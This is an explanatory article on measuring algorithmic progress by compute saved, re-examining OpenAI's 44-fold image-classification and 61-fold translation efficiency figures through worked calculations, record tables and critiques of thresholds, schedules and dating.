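# Algorithmic progress in machine translation and language models compared with image classification

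## Measuring algorithmic progress by the compute it saves

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods for building and training AI systems, as distinct from faster chips or larger budgets. Researchers often measure it by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one's performance. Hernandez and Brown, of the AI company OpenAI, did this for several tasks in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the computation needed had halved about every 16 months in image classification, a 44-fold reduction over seven years, and about every 6 months in English-to-French translation, a 61-fold reduction over three years.

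Taken at face value, the two rates mean that methods for language were improving more than twice as fast as methods for images. Compounded over seven years, the translation rate would have produced a saving of roughly 16,000-fold, compared with 44-fold for image classification. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the fields themselves and how much from the systems, scores and years chosen to calculate the rates. Judging this requires knowing what the rates measure.

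### What training costs

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To set them, a training program feeds the network an example, such as a photograph, and the network computes an output (the forward pass). The program compares the output with the right answer, works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over millions of examples, often going through the whole dataset many times. Each trip through the dataset is called an epoch.

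Nearly all of this work is arithmetic on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of it, which Our World in Data (2025) describes as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model once. A rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, is:

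$$\text{training compute} \approx 3 \times \text{FLOP per forward pass} \times \text{examples} \times \text{epochs}$$

The factor of 3 covers the forward pass and the backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier with which the OpenAI comparison starts, Hernandez and Brown list 0.77 billion operations per image, 1.28 million images and 90 epochs. Multiplied together and by 3, these come to about $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. Such counts can differ by a factor of two because, as Epoch AI warns, some software counts a multiplication plus an addition as one operation and some counts it as two. Dividing one count by another removes this difference only if both follow the same convention.

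A developer who wants better performance can buy chips that do more FLOP per dollar, spend more money, or find methods that get more out of each FLOP. Progress in chips is usually measured against Moore's law, the empirical observation, which Gordon Moore put in its current form in 1975, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The performance per dollar of AI hardware has grown at close to that pace, doubling every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025 according to Epoch AI. Total training compute for frontier language models has grown much faster, by about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Better chips supply only about 1.5x a year, so most of the rest presumably comes from larger budgets.

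Unlike counting in dollars, counting in FLOP separates better methods from these other two influences. Hernandez and Brown mention a public contest, DAWNBench, in which entrants cut the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy from 2,323 dollars to 12.60 dollars, a factor of 184. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold, and over a longer period. Cheaper cloud rental, newer chips and fuller use of each chip all lower the bill without changing how much arithmetic the method requires.

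This literature uses "algorithm" broadly, to cover the network's architecture (how its parts connect), the rule for updating its parameters, and the way a developer divides a given amount of compute between a larger model and more data. The compute counts include only the final training run, not the failed attempts and searches that came before it. Most also leave out techniques that improve a model after its main training.

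### Scores for images, translation and text

A saving in compute means something only if performance stays the same, so every measurement needs a score.

The standard test for image classification comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled images. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), an annual contest that began in 2010 used a subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A classifier ranks the categories for each test image, and its top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among its five best guesses. Allowing five guesses makes sense because a photograph often shows several things but has only one label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that labelling every object in every image would have been very expensive. The winning top-5 error, which is 100% minus the accuracy, fell from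 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest.

For translation the test is a set of English sentences with French versions by human translators, from a 2014 shared task known as WMT-14. The score is BLEU. It is based on the share of the system's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, that also occur in the human reference translation. With $p_1$ to $p_4$ for those four shares,

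$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times b \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $b$ is 1 for output at least as long as the reference and smaller for output that is too short. (Without $b$, a system could score well by translating only the easy words.) There are many good ways to translate a sentence, so even an excellent translation falls well short of 100. For the 61-fold figure, OpenAI gives the score that both systems had to reach as 34.8 BLEU.

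The third task is next-word prediction, or language modelling, which is how developers train systems such as ChatGPT in the first place. The model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

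Loss and perplexity both measure how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/20 every time, its loss is about 3.0 and its perplexity is 20, the same as if it chose at random among 20 equally likely tokens. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses scores on Wikipedia articles (the WikiText datasets) and on an older collection called the Penn Treebank, because researchers have tested language models on these texts for many years.

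Points of BLEU can't be converted into points of top-5 accuracy. Even on a single scale, equal gains are not equal achievements. Hernandez and Brown note that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Measuring the compute needed to reach a given score partly solves this problem, because a FLOP is the same unit in every field, but it doesn't make the scores equally hard to reach.

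### Turning a saving into a rate

The efficiency factor $F$ is the compute that the older method needs divided by the compute that the newer one needs for the same performance. Many papers call it the compute-equivalent gain. If $m$ months separate the two methods, the doubling time is

$$T = \frac{m}{\log_2 F}$$

since $\log_2 F$ is the number of doublings that make up $F$. Efficiency doubles in $T$ months, and the compute needed for a fixed result halves in the same time. The corresponding yearly multiple is $2^{12/T}$.

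Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a new method needs an eighth of the compute of a method published 24 months earlier. Then $F = 8$, which is three doublings, so $T = 24/3 = 8$ months, and efficiency grows by a factor of $2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$ a year. If the estimate of the older system's compute is off by a factor of two, $F$ could be 4 or 16, and $T$ would be 12 or 6 months. Over seven years of steady progress at the same rate, that error would change $T$ by less than a month, so short comparisons need wider error bars than long ones.

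The 16-month doubling time for image classification corresponds to about 1.7x a year, and the 6-month doubling time for translation to 4x a year. Moore's law, with a doubling time of 24 months, gives 1.4x a year, or about 11x over seven years. On these figures, algorithmic progress in both fields outpaced Moore's law.

The formula gives a doubling time for any two systems, whether progress between them was steady or came in a single jump. If a jump falls inside a three-year window, $T$ is very short, but it is weak evidence about the rate of progress in the three years before or after.

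Researchers also use the efficiency factor to define effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by $F$ relative to a reference year. OpenAI compares this to adjusting prices for inflation, since a FLOP could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown applied the idea to the largest AI training runs, whose physical compute had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by the 25-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet by 2018 to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They call this part of their work speculative, and it relies on the strong assumption that a saving measured on one modest image task carries over to much larger runs on other tasks.

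### How researchers measure the saving

The most direct method is to compare compute at a fixed performance threshold. A researcher takes the score of a well-known older system and finds how much compute newer systems need to match it, either by retraining them or by using their published learning curves. Both headline figures from 2020 were produced this way, and the approach is still in use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, checks for later models that match an earlier model's estimated capability with less compute. The result is easy to understand but depends heavily on the threshold. Newer methods save little at a low threshold, which an old method can reach with slightly more compute, but at a high threshold the old method might need an enormous amount, and nearly all of the improvement looks algorithmic. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in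 computer vision*, estimate that the OpenAI rate for images could vary by around a factor of ten between an easy and a difficult threshold. The method also measures progress only after some system has reached the threshold, so it misses the progress that made reaching it possible. Hernandez and Brown suspect that this missing part is often the larger one, perhaps 100x or more, though they argue for that figure rather than measure it.

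Fitting a statistical model to many published systems avoids relying on one threshold. The researcher collects each system's score, publication date, training compute (or model size) and amount of training data, and fits an equation that predicts the score from the rest. Such equations build on scaling laws, which are formulas for how performance improves as models and datasets grow. If publication a year later improves the predicted score as much as doubling the compute, then efficiency doubles every year. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for ImageNet classifiers, and Ho and colleagues for about 231 language models. The approach uses far more evidence than a comparison of two systems and requires no retraining. Its main weakness is that newer models have usually also been bigger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, as Epoch AI acknowledges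 in its summary of the language-model work. The estimate therefore depends on the form of the equation, especially the assumption that efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate.

Controlled experiments deal with that confusion by changing one component, such as the rule for updating parameters, and holding the rest constant. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, train language models this way and record how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. They write a method's efficiency factor as a function of compute, $f(C)$, rather than a single number, defined so that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as the old one with compute $C$. The saving is the same at every scale if $f$ is constant, but if $f$ rises with $C$, it is a scale-dependent gain, whose size depends on the developer's compute and on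 the reference algorithm, the older method used as the baseline. This method gives the clearest evidence about causes of the three, but it can measure the effect of only those changes that someone thought to test. Training every variant also takes so much compute that the models have to be small, so any claim about frontier systems requires extrapolating over several orders of magnitude in compute.

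## Image classification from AlexNet to EfficientNet, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown arrived at the 44-fold saving in image classification by training open-source versions of AlexNet and 14 later networks on ImageNet and counting the epochs each needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. They got the count for one more network, EfficientNet-b0, from its developers.

Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which their own copy of AlexNet reached after 90 epochs. The figure in the original AlexNet paper is 83.0%. Differences in scoring may explain part of this gap, since Hernandez and Brown tested only one central crop of each image and not every original paper did the same. They mostly kept the training settings that came with the software and did little tuning. On one network, ResNet-18, they tried higher and lower learning rates (the learning rate sets how far the parameters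 move at each training step), and the suggested value worked best.

The AlexNet run worked out in the previous section took $2.66 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. For EfficientNet-b0, the same formula gives

$$4 \times (0.39 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.28 \times 10^{6}) \times 3 \approx 6.0 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOP}$$

and dividing AlexNet's total by this gives 44.

The paper's appendix contains two errors. The printed formula leaves out the factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes, although the totals include it. The column of totals is labeled "teraflop/s-days" but is in units of $10^{15}$ FLOP. (A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, so AlexNet's total is about 3.1 teraflop/s-days, not 266.) The counts also seem to treat a multiplication plus an addition as one operation, because the figure for ShuffleNet equals the 140 million multiply-adds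 that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) report in *ShuffleNet*. None of this changes the ratio.

### The record series

Between 2012 and 2019, six networks held the record for the lowest compute needed to reach this threshold. The dates are from OpenAI's online tracker and the rest is from Hernandez and Brown.

| Network | Date | Epochs needed | Billion FLOP per image | Training compute ($10^{15}$ FLOP) | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving from cheaper epochs | Efficiency factor |
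|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

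A network can save compute by learning from fewer passes through the data (epochs) or by doing less arithmetic on each image, and the record holders differ a lot in how much they do of each. GoogLeNet does 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but needs only 8 epochs. ShuffleNet, a design for phones, needs 24 epochs, but each takes 5.5 times less compute than one of AlexNet's. EfficientNet-b0 needs only 4 epochs and does about half as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet.

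The 16-month doubling time is an average over uneven progress. GoogLeNet's record stood for 31 months, and then MobileNet and ShuffleNet cut the compute almost fivefold within eleven weeks. This unevenness has little effect on the estimate over the whole period. The doubling time is 15.4 months for the 44-fold reduction between June 2012 and May 2019, and 15.7 months for the 25-fold reduction that ShuffleNet v2 had reached a year earlier.

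Several networks that recognise images much better than AlexNet never held the record for reaching AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1% with the least compute. VGG-11 needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach that level, and ResNet-50, one of the most widely used networks of the decade, needed about twice as much as the older GoogLeNet. These networks went on to accuracies that AlexNet couldn't reach, but measuring only the compute needed to reach 79.1% doesn't capture that advantage.

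### Where the savings came from

Hernandez and Brown credit the improvement to sparsity, batch normalisation, residual connections, architecture search and a better choice of network size. They ran only a few ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed), so the attribution is mostly their judgement, based partly on what each network's designers claimed.

All of these are convolutional networks. Each layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a channel, a map of where some pattern occurs. In a dense layer, every filter reads every channel from the previous layer. Sparsity means leaving out many of those connections.

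ShuffleNet shows how much arithmetic this can save. A typical block of ResNet-50 narrows its $c$ channels to $m$, applies 3×3 filters to those, and widens the result to $c$ channels again. This takes $2cm + 9m^2$ multiply-adds for each position in the image. A ShuffleNet block does the narrowing and widening within $g$ separate groups of channels and applies each 3×3 filter to a single channel, which reduces the number of multiply-adds to $2cm/g + 9m$. With $c = 256$, $m = 64$ and $g = 4$, that is 8,768 instead of 69,632, about an eighth. The network learns less well if information never passes between groups, so ShuffleNet reorders, or shuffles, its channels between steps. When Zhang and colleagues removed the shuffle from a version with eight groups, its top-1 error (the share of images for which the network's best guess is wrong) rose from 32.4% to 37.6%.

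GoogLeNet's designers named sparsity as their main inspiration, so Hernandez and Brown credit sparsity with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3x gain. They attribute the remaining 5.8x of ShuffleNet v2's gain to batch normalisation and residual connections. Batch normalisation keeps training stable by rescaling the values inside a network to a standard average and spread for each batch of images. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

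The evidence that batch normalisation and shortcut connections matter is stronger than the evidence for how much of the progress they account for. Hernandez and Brown couldn't get a ShuffleNet to learn at all without batch normalisation, though they suspect that carefully chosen starting parameters would have helped. Zhang and colleagues compared networks built from different kinds of block, all with batch normalisation and the same compute per image. Plain blocks gave a top-1 error of 50.7% and ResNet blocks 37.3%, but ResNet blocks also have a narrow middle, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the shortcut. Separately measured gains also don't simply multiply. The inventors of batch normalisation reported that it cut the compute needed to reach the accuracy of Inception, a network of the GoogLeNet family, by a factor of 14. That is more than the entire improvement from GoogLeNet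 to EfficientNet-b0 at AlexNet's accuracy, about 10x.

In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) found EfficientNet-b0 by using a program to search for architectures that combined high accuracy with few FLOP. Under their scoring rule, a design with twice the FLOP of another ranked equally if its accuracy was about 5% higher in relative terms. Hernandez and Brown put EfficientNet-b0's advantage over ShuffleNet v2 at 1.8x. Some of that advantage may come from training, since Tan and Le used a different rule for updating the parameters and automatically chosen distortions of the training images. They credit their results partly to better training settings.

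The 44x figure excludes the compute used in the search. It also excludes the compute saved because some newer methods train well under a wider range of settings, so developers have fewer failed runs. Hernandez and Brown don't try to quantify either effect.

Tan and Le found that a network improves most when its depth, width (the number of channels) and image resolution grow together. Scaling EfficientNet-b0 up to about 1.8 billion FLOP per image gave at most 79.1% top-1 accuracy when only one of the three was increased, and 81.1% when all three were. Hernandez and Brown applied the same rule in reverse to shrink ResNet-50, which cut the compute it needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 2.1. That would be slightly less than GoogLeNet needs, so ResNet-50 did poorly at this threshold largely because it was bigger than necessary.

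### How much the setup affects the result

AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy by epoch 62, and the other 28 epochs, nearly a third of its training compute, added only 0.3 points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping at epoch 62 would have reduced the efficiency factor from 44x to 30x. This problem affects any comparison at the older model's final score, because the older model's compute includes the flat end of its learning curve, while the newer model passes the same score on the steep part of its own.

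The learning-rate schedule made an even bigger difference. The learning rate sets the size of training steps, and developers usually start it high and lower it later. The standard schedule cut it tenfold every 30 epochs, and accuracy jumped after each cut, so many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's level at exactly epoch 31, whatever their design. Hernandez and Brown switched to a gradual decline for every network except AlexNet, which often raised measured efficiency by 2 to 4x without meaningfully changing final accuracy. GoogLeNet, for example, needed 8 epochs with the gradual schedule. If it had needed 31, its efficiency factor would have been 1.1 instead of 4.3.

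The change seems reasonable, because the stepped schedule made it hard to see how quickly the newer networks could learn. But a developer in 2012 could have smoothed AlexNet's schedule too, and Hernandez and Brown don't report whether AlexNet would then have needed fewer than 90 epochs. Some of the 44x may therefore come from a change that might also have helped AlexNet.

EfficientNet-b0's count also comes from a modified run. Its developers normally begin with five epochs of warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually. The run for this comparison lasted only four epochs, so the warm-up was shortened to one. With so few epochs, each one has a large effect on the result. A five-epoch run would have given 36x, and an eight-epoch run 22x.

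Over seven years, though, errors of this size change the rate only slightly. An efficiency factor of 22x would mean a doubling time of 19 months, and 88x would mean 13 months. Matching the translation rate would take the roughly 16,000x mentioned earlier, which is far more than any plausible correction to the epochs or the schedule would give.

Hernandez and Brown also examined whether the rate depends on the accuracy threshold, in what they call a shallow investigation at ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%. They report that four years after ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger version of b0, needed 10x less compute to reach that level, with a doubling time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months at AlexNet's level.

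The published numbers for this comparison don't fit together, however. A 10-fold saving over four years gives a doubling time of about 14 months, not 17. The online tracker lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, which is a ratio of 23. The repository behind the tracker, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, repeats the same figures, so it doesn't settle the matter. (OpenAI invited other researchers to submit new records there, but the repository lists only the original entries.)

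The most likely explanation is a missing factor of 3. EfficientNet-b1 needed 71 epochs at 0.70 billion FLOP per image, or about 0.74 teraflop/s-days without that factor and 2.2 with it. With the factor, the compute saving is between 7x and 8x, which over four years does give a doubling time of 16 or 17 months. The starting date is also doubtful, because the tracker dates ResNet-50 to January 2015, but its paper only appeared that December. The doubling time at this threshold is between about 12 and 18 months, depending on which figures one accepts. That range is compatible with the AlexNet result, but it supports that result less strongly than the near-identical figures of 16 and 17 months suggest.

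### Savings in running costs and in dollars

The compute needed to run a trained network (inference) fell at about the same rate as the compute needed to train one. Hernandez and Brown report that inference at AlexNet's accuracy took 18 times less compute after five years, which means efficiency doubled every 15 months. At ResNet-50's accuracy, inference took 10 times less compute after three and a half years, which means efficiency doubled every 13 months. They caution that they have far fewer data points for inference than for training.

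The 18x figure comes from a half-width ShuffleNet that does 38 million multiply-adds per image, compared with 720 million for AlexNet. When Zhang and colleagues timed such a network on a phone processor, it ran only about 13 times faster than AlexNet. Operation counts don't include the time spent reading and writing memory.

The 184-fold fall in dollar costs comes from *DAWNBench*, a contest run by Stanford University's DAWN research group. The group ranked entries by the price of the cloud machines needed to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy, close to ResNet-50's level.

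Much of that fall did not come from better algorithms. According to Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training*, the contest's list of results, the fall starts from a 2,323-dollar run, one of the organisers' own entries from October 2017. It trained ResNet-152, which does nearly three times as much arithmetic per image as ResNet-50, for more than 13 days on four graphics chips. The organisers posted another run that month at 1,113 dollars, and measured from that one, the fall is 88-fold. The fall ends with Google's 12.60-dollar run from September 2018 (Hernandez and Brown give the year as 2017), which trained ResNet-50 in under three hours on a TPU, a chip that Google designed for neural networks. At a doubling time of 16 months, algorithmic progress would have contributed only about 1.6x over those 11 months.

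Google's March 2018 entry trained ResNet-50 on the same type of rented machine for 82.07 dollars, so the cost fell 6.5-fold in six months without a change in the network design or the listed hardware. The run became 4.5 times faster, and the hourly price dropped by 30%. The list doesn't show how much of the extra speed came from fuller use of the chip and how much from needing less arithmetic. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* credits the contest's early gains to hardware, software frameworks and algorithms together. By March 2020 the cheapest entry cost 7.43 dollars.

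### Progress that the threshold leaves out

Hernandez and Brown think 44x is more likely too low than too high, partly because developers tune newer networks for final accuracy and not for reaching 79.1% quickly. Further tuning could therefore only have increased the savings. The copy of AlexNet probably also had better starting parameters than the original. They add that the figure omits gains from less precise arithmetic and fuller use of each chip, but a FLOP count is meant to exclude these.

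Their main reason is that a count starting with AlexNet misses the progress that made AlexNet possible. They don't estimate that earlier progress for images, but they give an example from the board game Go. They suggest that scaling up DQN, a 2013 method that learned to play Atari games, to the level of the champion program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. The factor becomes astronomical further back in time, because before any clever method existed the only option was to search every possibility. They conclude that algorithmic progress on a task might often be faster before a system first succeeds at it than afterwards. OpenAI compares this to the "tick-tock" pattern in chip manufacturing, in which a new capability is very expensive at first and refinements then make it cheap.

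The 44x figure almost certainly leaves something out, but the argument is little help in estimating how much. The amount depends on how poor a baseline one picks, and the 1,000x figure for Go is a guess.

The omission also doesn't explain why image classification appears to have progressed more slowly than translation. AlexNet's gain came before June 2012, outside the seven-year period. The older of the two translation systems was also a new capability, and the 61x figure excludes whatever gain made it possible.

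The image figure does leave out the progress of networks such as ResNet-50 at higher accuracies within the seven years. AlexNet levelled off at 79.1%, so its learning curve doesn't show how much compute it would have needed to reach 92.9%, or whether any amount would have been enough. Hernandez and Brown suggest that researchers could estimate the compute needed for such runs by fitting scaling laws.

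## Machine translation from seq2seq to the Transformer, 2014 to 2017

For translation, Hernandez and Brown compared three systems that Google researchers had built, rather than training their own: seq2seq ("sequence to sequence") from 2014, GNMT (Google's Neural Machine Translation system) from 2016, and the Transformer from 2017. On English-to-French translation, the Transformer matched seq2seq's score with 61 times less compute and GNMT's higher score with 9 times less. In both comparisons, the design changed from a network that reads a sentence word by word to one that processes all its words at once.

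### Recurrent networks in seq2seq and GNMT

A translation often differs from the original in length and word order, so a network can't simply convert each word in turn. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, solved this with recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary called the hidden state. If $x_t$ is the list of numbers that represents word $t$, a simple recurrent network computes its new state from that word and the previous state:

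$$h_t = \text{sigm}(W_x\, x_t + W_h\, h_{t-1})$$

$W_x$ and $W_h$ contain the network's parameters, and sigm maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. Such a network has trouble learning connections between distant words because the signal has to pass through every step in between.

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reduces this problem by adding a separate memory $c_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot u_t, \qquad m_t = o_t \odot c_t$$

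Here $u_t$ is new content, $m_t$ is the output, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its previous output. They control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new content to add and how much to pass on. If $f_t$ stays near 1, the network can carry information across many words almost unchanged.

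Seq2seq consists of two LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder, with four layers each. The encoder reads the English sentence and represents it as 8,000 numbers. The decoder starts from these numbers and produces the French sentence one word at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of 80,000 words. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that during training, the decoder receives the true translation as input, and the errors in its predictions are used to adjust both LSTMs.

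Small changes to this design had large effects. When Sutskever and colleagues reversed the word order of the English sentences, BLEU rose from 25.9 to 30.6. They suspect this helped because it put the first English words right before the first French ones.

The seq2seq model had to squeeze a whole sentence into a fixed number of values, which created a bottleneck. In the same month as the seq2seq paper, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio proposed attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's output for every source word and give more weight to the relevant ones. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, combined attention with much deeper LSTMs, with eight layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, and added residual connections to make networks this deep trainable.

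GNMT also splits rare words into common fragments, called wordpieces, so it can handle words that are missing from a fixed list. With 32,000 wordpieces it scored 38.95 BLEU, while a version that used whole words scored 37.90. A second training stage rewarded the system directly for translations that closely matched the reference, which raised the score to 39.92. Human raters saw no benefit from this stage. On a scale from 0 to 6, they gave a group of eight GNMT models an average of 4.46 before it and 4.44 after it.

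### How the Transformer replaces recurrence with attention

An LSTM can't process the tenth word of a sentence until it has finished the ninth. Graphics chips (GPUs) get their speed from doing thousands of calculations at once, so a long chain of small steps leaves much of their capacity idle. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the chain by using attention alone to pass information between words.

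In each layer of the Transformer, every word produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked in the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

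where $d_k$ is the length of each key and softmax is the function that produces the weights. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. A layer does this several times in parallel with different parameters (eight times in the smaller "base" model), and then passes each word through a small network of its own. Attention takes no account of word order, so the Transformer adds a signal for each word's position. During training, a mask stops the decoder from looking at later words of the true translation, which allows it to learn from every position in a sentence at once.

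It isn't obvious why the Transformer should need fewer FLOP, because a complete Transformer layer does more arithmetic than an LSTM layer of the same width. If each word is represented by a list of $d$ numbers, producing the queries, keys and values, combining the results and running the small network takes about $12d^2$ multiplications per word, whereas an LSTM layer takes about $8d^2$. Vaswani and colleagues point out that for a sentence of $n$ words, attention takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations per layer, compared with $n d^2$ for recurrence. For 30 words and $d = 512$, that is about one-seventeenth as many operations, but the comparison excludes the steps that make up the $12d^2$.

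The saving must therefore come from needing a smaller network or less training text. Vaswani and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Attention connects any two words in one step, while a recurrent layer needs up to $n$ steps, and shorter paths make it easier to learn how distant words relate. They didn't test this explanation separately, and their experiments show that other choices also mattered. On English-to-German translation, the base model's score fell from 25.8 to 24.6 BLEU without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent memorisation.

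### The 61-fold and 9-fold calculations

For the first comparison, Hernandez and Brown put seq2seq's training compute at $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and that of the base Transformer at $3.3 \times 10^{18}$. The Transformer reached seq2seq's 34.8 BLEU about 20% of the way through its training, so

$$\frac{4.0 \times 10^{19}}{0.20 \times 3.3 \times 10^{18}} \approx 61$$

For the second, they used GNMT and the larger "big" Transformer, which reached 39.92 BLEU about 68% of the way through:

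$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{20}}{0.68 \times 2.3 \times 10^{19}} \approx 9$$

(The accompanying text refers to the base Transformer and to seq2seq's score here, but the numbers belong to the big Transformer and GNMT.)

Hernandez and Brown give the periods as three years and one year, and the doubling times as 6 and 4 months. OpenAI's tracker dates all three systems to January of the year they came out, which would explain the round periods. The papers came out in September 2014, September 2016 and June 2017, so the gaps are 33 and 9 months. Over those gaps, the 61-fold gain (5.9 doublings) gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, and the 9-fold gain (3.2 doublings) gives 2.8 months.

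Vaswani and colleagues also list the compute of other translation systems from the period. The table adds seq2seq, with the compute figure that Hernandez and Brown used.

| System | First published | English-to-French BLEU | Training compute ($10^{18}$ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq, five LSTMs | September 2014 | 34.8 | 40 |
| Deep-Att, a deep LSTM system | June 2016 | 39.2 | 100 |
| GNMT, after its second stage | September 2016 | 39.9 | 140 |
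| MoE, LSTMs with specialised sub-networks | January 2017 | 40.6 | 120 |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional system | May 2017 | 40.5 | 150 |
| Transformer, base | June 2017 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | June 2017 | 41.8 | 23 |

From June 2016 to May 2017, systems that scored around 40 BLEU all used between 100 and 150 units of compute. The Transformer then scored higher with 23 units. The drop in compute looks much more like a single jump than a steady halving every few months.

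A doubling time calculated from a jump depends on where the period ends, and here it ends on the day of the jump. If nobody had improved on the Transformer's efficiency by May 2019, when the image series ends, the 61-fold saving would have taken 56 months, a doubling time of 9.4 months. That is still faster than the 16 months for image classification, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

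### Testing the 61-fold figure

Sutskever and colleagues reached seq2seq's 34.8 BLEU with an ensemble, combining the predictions of five LSTM systems that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training examples. A single system scored 30.59. If the compute figure covered only one of the five, the comparison would greatly understate the Transformer's advantage.

The figure does cover all five. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute behind well-known AI systems, estimates seq2seq's compute from the ten days that training took on eight GPUs. It assumes that each GPU achieved a third of its peak speed of 3.5 trillion operations per second:

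$$(10 \times 86{,}400) \times 8 \times (3.5 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.33 \approx 8.0 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

This figure is for one model, because OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the original version of the analysis, states in a note that it ignores ensembles. Five times this amount is $4.0 \times 10^{19}$. The tracker's figures confirm the multiplication, since it labels the system an ensemble and lists it at 465 teraflop/s-days, five times the 93 for a single model.

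Counting all five models is consistent, but an ensemble may have been an inefficient way to reach 34.8 BLEU. An ensemble of two scored 33.27, and adding three more models gained only 1.5 points. A single larger LSTM might have reached the same score with less compute, but Sutskever and colleagues don't report training one.

One way around the problem is to use the score of a single seq2seq model, 30.59 BLEU, as the threshold. The Transformer must have passed that score no later than it passed 34.8, so the efficiency factor is at least

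$$\frac{8.0 \times 10^{18}}{0.20 \times 3.3 \times 10^{18}} \approx 12$$

It would be 61 again if the Transformer reached that point within the first 4% of its training, which is possible, since networks usually improve fastest at the start. The published numbers don't show where between these values it lies, or whether it is higher still.

The 20% is also approximate. It comes from a learning curve that Niki Parmar, one of the Transformer's developers, shared with Hernandez and Brown. The efficiency factor would be 81 if the true share were 15%, and 48 if it were 25%. Comparing the complete training runs avoids the learning curve and also gives about 12x, or a doubling time of 9.2 months. But the Transformer finished at 38.1 BLEU, 3.3 points above seq2seq, so 12x is best read as a lower bound. If 12x were the right figure and no further progress had followed by May 2019, the doubling time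 would have been 15.6 months, about the same as for images.

The two compute figures also rely on different assumptions. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and by 9.5 trillion operations per second for each GPU. OpenAI's analysis lists the Transformer at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or $7.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, a third of Vaswani and colleagues' figure for the big model. OpenAI seems to have treated 9.5 trillion as the peak speed and assumed, as it usually does, that the GPUs ran at a third of it. Applying the same assumption to the base model would raise the efficiency factor from 61 to about 180.

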